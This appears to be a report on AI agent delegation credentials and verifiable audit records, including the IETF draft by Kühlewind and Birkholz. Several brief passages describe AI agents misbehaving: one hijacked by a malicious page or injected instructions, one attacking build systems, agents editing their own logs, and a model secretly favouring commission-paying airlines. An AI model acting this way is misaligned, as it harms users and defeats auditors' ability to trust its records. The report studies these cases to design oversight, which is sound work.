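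OAuth has traditionally identified a piece of software rather than one running copy of it. Workload identity gives each running copy its own short-lived credential and key. In a sample from Alibaba, the token identifies the agent as "agent-001", contains its public key and expires after an hour. If somebody hijacks one copy, the operator can block it and leave the others running.

South and colleagues combined several of these ideas in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). They proposed three linked tokens, one for the user, one for the AI agent and one for the permission that connects them. They also suggested translating a user's plain-language instructions into precise access rules that a person could inspect. The translation is the hard part, because an instruction such as "don't buy anything extravagant" doesn't correspond to one specific spending limit.

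### A delegation that never happened

In February 2026, a message to the OAuth group's mailing list described a weakness in token exchange. The server receives one token for the person and another for the software that would act for them. It checks that each token is genuine, but the standard doesn't require it to check that both belong to the same delegation. Sweeney explains that a compromised program in the middle of a chain could combine tokens from two unrelated tasks and receive a correctly signed token for a delegation that never took place.

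The standard treats the earlier links in the chain as information only, so servers shouldn't use them to decide whether to grant access. An investigator would probably still rely on them, because they appear to show which AI agents passed the task along.

Sweeney's remedy is a signed receipt for every step, which identifies the old and new tokens, the two AI agents and the permission passed between them. A central server issues the receipts. It also keeps the user's real tokens in a vault and makes requests on the AI agents' behalf, so an attacker who hijacks an AI agent can't steal those tokens from it. The drawback is that one server has access to every request and becomes an attractive target.

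### How the two routes compare

| | OAuth with token exchange | Chains of verifiable credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes down a delegation | An authorisation server | Whoever passes on the permission |
| What the shop has to trust | A server at another organisation | The organisations that vouch for users and AI agents |
| How to cancel a permission | The server refuses to issue the next token, and old ones soon expire | The shop checks the status of every credential in the chain |
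| Who can see the whole chain | The server | Often the shop as well |
| Main obstacle | Standard tokens don't record the limits set at each step | Few shops have the software to check them |

The routes in the table overlap. Diaconu and colleagues attach verifiable credentials to OAuth's existing way of describing an application. In an IETF draft, an OAuth client signs a more restricted token for the next program, and the service checks the whole series of tokens, much as the bookshop does with Dana's records.

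OAuth is the easier choice inside one company, where a single server can record every delegation and cancel it quickly. Credentials have a clearer advantage when an AI agent deals with hundreds of unfamiliar shops, because the agent doesn't have to register with each one. The shops still need trust lists, which the draft by Diaconu and colleagues requires.

### What the credentials reveal about the user

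The more an AI agent proves about its task, the more a shop can learn about the person behind it. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an AI agent for a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline normally learns from its website only that somebody looked at flights, but a detailed mandate could reveal the medical condition, the budget and the interview.

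Flanagan is most concerned that different services could link these details. If Dana's assistant uses the same identifier at a pharmacy, an employment agency and a bookshop, the three can combine their records. Diaconu and colleagues also list this as a threat and note that the organisation behind the AI agent can't prevent it once others have the credential. This resembles the tracking of web users, but an AI agent's credentials can also show what the user wanted and which decisions they were willing to leave to the agent.

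Selective disclosure helps with part of this. In AP2, the AI agent has to hide the parts of an open mandate that a purchase doesn't need, so the bookshop wouldn't learn that Dana was also considering wine. Hiding the spending limit also matters, because a shop that knew the sub-agent could spend €40 might raise the atlas's price from €34 to €39. But AP2 lets a shop process its own payments, in which case it receives the payment mandate and sees the limit anyway.

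As with Ruiz's SD-JWT credential, services can still recognise an unchanged key or signature. Sweeney recommends a new key for each session, which makes it harder for shops, but not the central server, to link sessions. The payment company still knows whose card it is charging. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) lets organisations choose whether to show the whole chain, part of it or only the AI agent now acting. An investigator would prefer to see the whole chain, while a user looking for a new job would prefer to show only the current agent.

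### Which of these systems people use

| System | Questions it answers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth access tokens | For whom, and what it may do | In wide use for nearly two decades |
| Web Bot Auth | Which software | In use at OpenAI and Cloudflare |
| OAuth identity chaining | For whom, across organisations | The IETF approved it for publication in 2026 |
| Proposals by Diaconu, Liu, Prasad, Sweeney and their colleagues | For whom, and what each step may do | Drafts without official standing |
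| AP2 | For whom, and what it may buy | Published, with sample code that imitates payment companies |
| KYA-OS | All four | Demonstrations |

Shopping assistants are arriving faster than these standards. McConvey (2026), in *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve*, reported new shopping and merchant agents in September, while Visa, Mastercard and others were still working out how to identify them. Google's own "agentic checkout" buys directly on a shop's website at the user's direction. According to the AP2 documentation, mandates will become critical "in the near future", when users delegate purchases fully. Nobody seems to have published a count of real purchases made with a signed mandate.

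Many AI agents' tools lack basic protection, and fixing this requires no new standard. Diaconu and colleagues cite a 2026 measurement study of remote MCP servers, which found that a large fraction let anyone use their tools without authentication, and that those with OAuth often had flaws.

Payment companies have the strongest reason to agree on a standard, because they have to settle disputes. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, has published a draft framework for card payments by AI agents and asked for comments. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for a single winning protocol, because there probably won't be one.

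The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, is trying to reduce the number of frameworks for showing whom an AI agent acts for. In April 2026 it started a working group on how agents prove their authority, and took over AP2 from Google and a related framework, Verifiable Intent, from Mastercard (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Members from Amazon, Google and Okta co-chair the new group, while Visa and Mastercard lead the one on payments (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Members will evaluate and change both frameworks.

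In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, says the question of who is behind an AI agent is unresolved. Shikiar wants signed proof of what a person authorised and within what limits. *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* (McConvey, 2026) reports that FIDO also sees the EU's digital identity wallets as a foundation for this. The delays to those wallets will hold up any scheme that depends on them.

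NIST favours starting with existing standards. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre proposed a project to demonstrate how established standards, including OAuth, could be applied to AI agents. *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post (Fisher, 2026), presents strong identity as a foundation that AI agents need. Starting with existing standards seems sensible for a company's own AI agents, which can use OAuth today, but a demonstration won't by itself supply the missing record of limits at each step.

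### What a valid mandate doesn't show

A valid mandate does not show that the AI agent understood or obeyed it. Suppose Dana told her assistant that her colleague collects antique maps, and the sub-agent bought a children's atlas for €34. Every check would still pass, because the signatures match, the amount is within the limit and the bookshop is on the list.

The mandate may also misstate what Dana wanted, because in AP2 the AI agent drafts it. The agent has to tell her what it understood before she approves the mandate. This will catch some mistakes, but people often approve screens without reading them carefully. If Dana approves a mistaken mandate, the signed text would count against her in a dispute, even if her original message had been clear.

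Google presents signed mandates as an answer to AI agents that misread a request or invent product details. A mandate limits how much money a bad purchase can lose, but it does not prevent bad purchases within that limit. If a malicious web page leads the sub-agent to buy something useless, Dana can still lose up to €40.

An AI agent with valid credentials can do far more harm when its limits are loose. Diaconu and colleagues describe an autonomous AI agent that attacked technology companies' software build systems for several days in early 2026. It held valid credentials throughout and ran its own commands at several targets. One target escaped because a code review step detected the injected instructions and did not follow them. Signed limits could have blocked actions the agent was not permitted to take, but recognising harmful actions it was permitted to take would still have required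 a check like that review.

Dana could prevent the wrong purchase by listing the exact atlas in the mandate, which AP2 allows. The bookshop's software would then reject anything else, but she would have to choose the present herself.

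## Audit records that outsiders can check, 2026

If Dana wants a refund for a present that her AI agent chose badly, she has to show what the agent did. The fullest record is usually a log kept by the company that runs the agent, and that company may have to pay if the log shows a mistake. The company could edit the log, delete lines or hand over only the parts that help its case, and Dana couldn't tell. Even an honest company would struggle to prove that it had done none of this.

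Horizon, the UK Post Office's accounting system, is an example of the harm records can do when outsiders can't check them. British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, largely on evidence from Horizon that money was missing. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. It also found that staff at Fujitsu, which built the system, could change a branch's records remotely without the branch knowing. The Post Office had denied for years that this was possible.

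Intruders can also alter a log. Fox-IT investigated the break-in at DigiNotar and found that most of the logs were on servers the intruder had taken over, and that someone had tampered with them. Suspicious entries were still useful, but their absence proved nothing. The same problem arises without a break-in when an AI agent can write to its own log.

### Records from the user, the AI agent and the service

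Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose collecting records from several parties and storing them out of the AI agent's reach. Kühlewind works at Ericsson and Birkholz at Fraunhofer SIT, a German security research institute. Their draft, written for the IETF, has three parties record their own part of a task:

- The user's side records what the user asked for and approved.
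- The AI agent's side records its decisions, its actions and any work it hands on.
- The service, such as an airline's booking system, records the request as it arrived, not as the AI agent reported it.

The records go to an audit store, preferably run by someone other than the AI agent's operator. An auditor, who might work for a regulator or a court, later compares the records. The design is for finding out afterwards what happened, so it would not stop a bad purchase.

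There are four types of record:

| Type | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Requests, answers, approvals and refusals | Dana asks for a flight |
| Action | One use of a tool or service, recorded where it took effect | The airline's system sells a ticket |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, and within what limits | Dana's assistant hands the booking to an agency |
| Authorisation transition | The old permission, the new one, and who or what changed it | Dana raises the price limit |

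Most logs lack transition records, which show changes to an AI agent's permissions. These permissions can change several times during one task, as a person approves a step or a token expires. A verifiable credential's status list shows only the credential's current status, but an auditor who replays the transition records in order can work out what the agent was allowed to do at 10:05, even if it lost that permission at 10:06.

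Each record carries a trace identifier, shared by all records of the same task, and a parent identifier, which points to the event that led to it. Programs pass both identifiers on with every request, in an access token or in web request headers, so nobody has to guess which records belong together. Websites already use a W3C standard called Trace Context to follow a request from server to server. Kühlewind and Birkholz would extend the standard to cover who is acting, for whom and with what permission.

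The draft is less clear about who writes the action records. The overview says that AI agents write them, while services write "service records", which are not among the four types. Elsewhere, action records come from the point where the action took effect, which would usually be the service. The difference matters to an overseer because an action record written by the AI agent is only the agent's own account.

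### A cheap flight that became a business-class ticket

In one of the draft's examples, a user asks an AI agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The user doesn't know which of the three companies involved to ask for a refund.

Kühlewind and Birkholz do not work out which record would settle the matter. Here is how it might go for Dana, with invented limits:

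```
int-1   Interaction   Dana to her assistant:
                      economy to Lisbon, up to €200

del-1   Delegation    assistant to the agency's agent:
                      economy, up to €200
                      parent: int-1

del-2   Delegation    agency's agent to the airline's agent:
                      any class, up to €900
                      parent: del-1

act-1   Action        airline's booking system:
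                      sold business class for €840, no cancellation
                      parent: del-2
```

The auditor starts at the ticket and follows the parent identifiers back:

1. The sale in `act-1` is within the limits of `del-2`, so the airline's agent did what the agency's agent asked.
2. `del-2` allows more than `del-1`. The agency's agent dropped the word "economy" and raised the price limit by €700.
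3. `del-1` matches `int-1`, so Dana's assistant passed on her request correctly.

The agency's agent is therefore at fault, but `del-2` shows this only when compared with `del-1`. Dana's assistant would be at fault if `del-1` had already allowed any class up to €900, and the airline's agent would be at fault if `del-2` had still required economy.

The agency has a reason to falsify `del-2`. If it writes "economy, up to €200", the airline appears to have ignored the limit. The airline can reply with its own record of the request it received, but the auditor has no way to choose between two contradictory records. If the agency's agent had signed the request, the airline could prove its case by producing the signed original. The audit store's signature can't replace the agent's, because it shows only what the store received.

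An authorisation transition record could clear all three companies. Perhaps economy was sold out, and Dana agreed to pay up to €900 for any class. The record would show the old limit, the new one and her approval. But Dana is unlikely to run recording software herself, so her assistant's app would probably write the record, and one of the three companies under suspicion supplies that app. AP2 has the same weakness when an AI company signs a mandate on a user's behalf. Dana can rule out an invented approval only if approvals need a key that she controls.

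Records can't show what a user meant by a vague request. The user in the draft asks only for a "cheap" flight, and €840 may be cheap for business class. Whether the agency owes a refund also depends on contracts and law. Flanagan suggests that liability may be the most compelling reason to identify AI agents, and the records would help determine it. Dana could take her complaint to one company and point to the step where her limit disappeared.

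### Attestation with RATS

An auditor may still doubt the software that wrote the agency's records. For this, Kühlewind and Birkholz use RATS (Remote Attestation Procedures), an architecture that the IETF published in January 2023. On the agency's server, it could work like this:

1. As the server starts, protected hardware hashes each program that it loads, including the one that writes the audit records.
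2. The hardware signs these hashes with a key that the agency can't read. It includes a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
3. A verifier, which may be another company, compares the hashes with those that the software's maker has published. It also checks the chip manufacturer's statement that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip.
4. The verifier signs its result, and the audit record includes or refers to it.

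If the agency had altered its recording program to leave out price limits, the program's hash would not match. But the right software can still process false input, and a language model can misread "economy" on a server that passes every check. Many companies also rent their model from another company, whose servers would need their own attestation.

The hardware is another weak point, because the company under suspicion keeps it in its own building. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security company Synkhronix described TEE.fail, an attack that extracted attestation keys from up-to-date Intel servers using physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment. An operator facing a very large claim might do this, though a booking agency probably wouldn't over one ticket.

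The draft also uses "attestation" for much weaker evidence, such as an AI agent's signature on its own record, which shows who made the statement but nothing about the software. An auditor therefore has to check which kind of attestation a record has. A record can include a note that hardware evidence was unavailable, which at least keeps readers from assuming that someone checked.

### Registration with SCITT

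Attestation doesn't stop the agency from replacing a record later. Kühlewind and Birkholz would prevent this with SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), which the IETF designed for software supply chains. A software company might use it to register a signed list of a product's components.

To register `del-2`, the auditing service signs it and sends it to a transparency log. The log's operator checks that the sender may submit such records, adds the entry and returns a receipt containing a proof that the entry is in the log. Anyone with the record and the receipt can check them without contacting the agency. This part of the design is fairly mature. By July 2026 the SCITT group was correcting small errors in the examples in a published specification, RFC 9943, according to slides from the IETF (2026).

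If the agency logs its record on Tuesday and Dana complains on Friday, the agency can't secretly replace it with a more favorable version. The agency could still have logged a false record on Tuesday, though it may not have known then that anyone would complain.

The parent identifiers also reveal some omissions. If `del-2` is missing, `act-1` points to a record that nobody can find. But no record points to the last one in a chain, so leaving it out creates no visible gap. If the agency's agent also sent Dana's passport details to an advertiser, the agency could omit the record of that transfer, and only the advertiser's own record would show it.

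### How much of this is optional?

Kühlewind and Birkholz let each audit system use attestation, a transparency log, both or neither, depending on how strong the evidence has to be. Later in the draft they expect "consequential" records to have both, but they don't define the word, so an airline might decide that the record of an €840 ticket purchase doesn't qualify.

They make a similar exception for the audit store. They write that accountability requires an independent auditing service, but they also allow each AI agent to keep its own store and exchange records with the agent it is dealing with. This is cheaper because it uses an existing connection. It also offers some protection, since the agency and the airline would each hold a copy of the other's records, so neither could change both copies alone. But Dana would have no copy, and the two companies could agree on a version that suits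 them. This form of the architecture therefore protects outsiders much less than an independent store does.

### Silent services, collusion and misaligned models

The draft lists three problems that the architecture does not solve. One is that a service may refuse to record what happened. If the airline keeps no records, Dana's auditor can still compare `del-1` with `del-2`, but has only the ticket as evidence of what the airline's agent did. Other companies could respond by refusing to deal with services that don't keep records, much as Chrome rejects certificates without a log's receipt. No company yet has that kind of influence over AI agents' records.

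Kühlewind and Birkholz only partly trust the audit store, and rely on the services' records and the transparency log to expose false entries. An operator worried about a dishonest verifier or log can use several and check that they agree. These checks fail if all the parties work together, which could happen without a conspiracy if one large technology company supplied the assistant, the store, the attestation and the log.

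The third problem is the alignment of the agent's model. A travel agency's model might have learned to favor airlines that pay the agency a commission. Each booking would stay within the customer's limits, and each record would be accurate. An auditor could detect the bias only by comparing thousands of bookings with the cheaper flights available at the time. The four record types don't clearly cover options the agent didn't choose. The architecture would make this data easier to collect, but someone would still have to suspect the bias and have access to many customers' records.

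### Privacy costs and remedies

Audit records can reveal a great deal about the user. If Dana tells her assistant that she is flying to a clinic, a full interaction record would include this. Transparency log entries are also meant to be permanent, and many people may be able to read them.

The main remedy is to register only a hash of the text and store the text itself privately. Dana's assistant could then delete the text later without damaging the log. For short messages, the program should add a random value before hashing, as SD-JWT does, or someone could guess the text from the hash. The program can also register tool results as hashes and encrypt anything sensitive so that only a particular auditor can read it.

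Hashes make some investigations harder, though. If the agency loses the text of `del-2`, investigators can't recover the price limit from the hash in the log, so at least one party without a stake in the dispute should keep a copy of the text. An outsider searching a log of hashes also can't tell which entries concern Dana's flight.

Even if the log stores only a hash of the content, it reveals that an interaction took place and when. The trace and parent identifiers can also show a service how large a task is, how it branches and who took part earlier. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that companies already use such traces from ordinary software to profile accounts, and that attackers use them for reconnaissance.

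They suggest giving each service a different identifier for the same user, or replacing the list of earlier participants with a meaningless code when a request leaves an organisation. Only the organisation that made the code would know who it stands for. The airline would learn nothing about Dana's assistant, but an auditor investigating the assistant's operator would need that operator to decode its own records. An independent store could hold the key instead, but whoever ran it would know much more about everyone.

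### The IETF's refusal in July and session in November

The draft has no formal standing and expires in March 2027 unless its authors renew it. They want the IETF to create a working group to turn it into a standard. The usual first step is a public session to discuss whether a group is needed.

Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026) requested such a session in May for an expected 100 or so people. The IETF declined on 6 July, and the request's public history gives no reason. Lack of interest in AI agents is an unlikely reason, because three of the five such sessions the IETF held in Vienna that month were about them.

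People on the IETF's mailing lists had raised objections in May. In a message forwarded by Birkholz (2026) in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, Thomas Fossati saw "quite a lot of overlap" with four existing groups working on OAuth, workload identity, RATS and SCITT. He called this "both good and bad" and suggested informing those groups early. Kühlewind's request lists two more groups with overlapping technology, including the one for Web Bot Auth. According to the request, only the data model for the records would be entirely new, and everything else would adapt or extend existing standards.

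The overlap justifies keeping the group's task small, but not doing nothing. A token can show that the agency's agent had permission, and an attestation can show which software it ran, but neither connects Dana's request to the ticket. Someone has to define that connection, and no existing group is responsible for it.

Dick Brooks asked how users, AI agents and services would prove their identities. Kühlewind replied that the group would rely on other groups for this, and added a sentence to the proposed charter saying so (Brooks, 2026, *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*). This keeps the work manageable, but the audit records will be only as reliable as the identity systems companies choose.

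Sweeney raised the more practical objection that many online shops recognise visitors by a cookie set at login, not through OAuth. If an AI agent uses Dana's login, the shop's records will probably show only that Dana visited. Sweeney asked for evidence that works with any kind of login, and for guidance on chains in which some steps don't use OAuth. Sweeney is developing a commercial product for this situation, but the point is good, since shopping is among the first things people will want AI agents to do. The September draft still builds delegation on OAuth.

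The IETF then scheduled a 90-minute session on auditing for its next meeting, held in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November. The agenda allotted ten minutes to the architecture, fifteen to three use cases, and thirty to an open discussion of the group's scope and charter. The organisers ruled out presentations of particular solutions. The IETF doesn't seem to have published minutes or a decision by early December.

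At a July session on how AI agents communicate, shows of hands were not binding, and participants still had to confirm any consensus on the mailing list, according to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026).

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC standards

Companies may have to keep logs long before the IETF finishes a standard. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The Act lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Those systems must log when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

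Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to retain the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 puts the same duty on organisations that use the system. The EU's amending regulation of July 2026 postponed these rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

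| | EU AI Act | Kühlewind and Birkholz |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | High-risk AI systems | Any AI agent that acts for someone |
| Contents | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | Requests, actions, delegations and changes in permission |
| Who keeps the records | The provider or user of the system | Preferably an independent store |
| Protection against later changes | No specific method | Signatures, and a transparency log for "consequential" records |
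| Storage time | At least six months | Left to later guidance |
| Force | Binding | Voluntary |

Flight booking isn't on the Act's list, so these duties would not help Dana. They would apply to an AI agent that rejects job applicants, but an employer could comply with an ordinary log on its own server. Authorities can demand the provider's logs, but the three articles don't give a rejected applicant the right to see them. A company could also use the IETF design to comply, which would give a regulator more reason to believe its logs.

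The international standards bodies ISO and IEC also address logging in their 2023 standard for managing AI in organisations, ISO/IEC 42001. It includes a measure under which an organisation decides when its AI systems should log events, at minimum while they are in use. A more detailed standard, ISO/IEC 24970, reached the stage where national bodies vote on a draft in 2025. It describes common capabilities and an information model for logging events in AI systems, for use alongside an organisation's risk management.

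ISO/IEC 24970 could help companies log similar events in a similar form, which would make it easier for an auditor to compare two AI agents. It mainly covers the log of one AI system. The IETF draft is mainly about connecting the records of several organisations, so a company could reasonably use both. The connections matter more in a dispute like Dana's, because each of the three companies might have a good log and still be unable to show where her limit disappeared.

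### Evidence from real incidents

There is no direct evidence yet that the proposed audit records help in a real incident. Kühlewind and Birkholz report no working version or trial, and their use cases, including the flight one, are hypothetical.

The closest evidence comes from the public logs of website certificates. In September 2015, Google found a certificate for google.com in the logs that it had never requested. Symantec, one of the largest issuers, had created it during testing. Symantec then reported 23 improper test certificates. Outsiders could check that count only because the logs were public, and Google found more improper certificates in them within a few minutes. Symantec looked again and found another 164 certificates for 76 domains, as well as 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered.

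This is good evidence that a public log can expose an incomplete account by the company under investigation. It is weaker evidence that a log would do the same for AI agents' audit records. Certificates are public, and Google knew to search for its own name. The records of Dana's flight would be private, and the log might contain only their hashes. She could check the records she received, but she couldn't search the log for those the agency left out.

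A trial with AI agents would not be hard to arrange. Researchers could plant faults in chains of agents like the one that booked Dana's flight, give some investigators the operators' ordinary logs and others the full audit records, and compare how often each group identified the company at fault. They should include cases in which one company lies, because honest companies could probably settle most disputes with the logs they already have.
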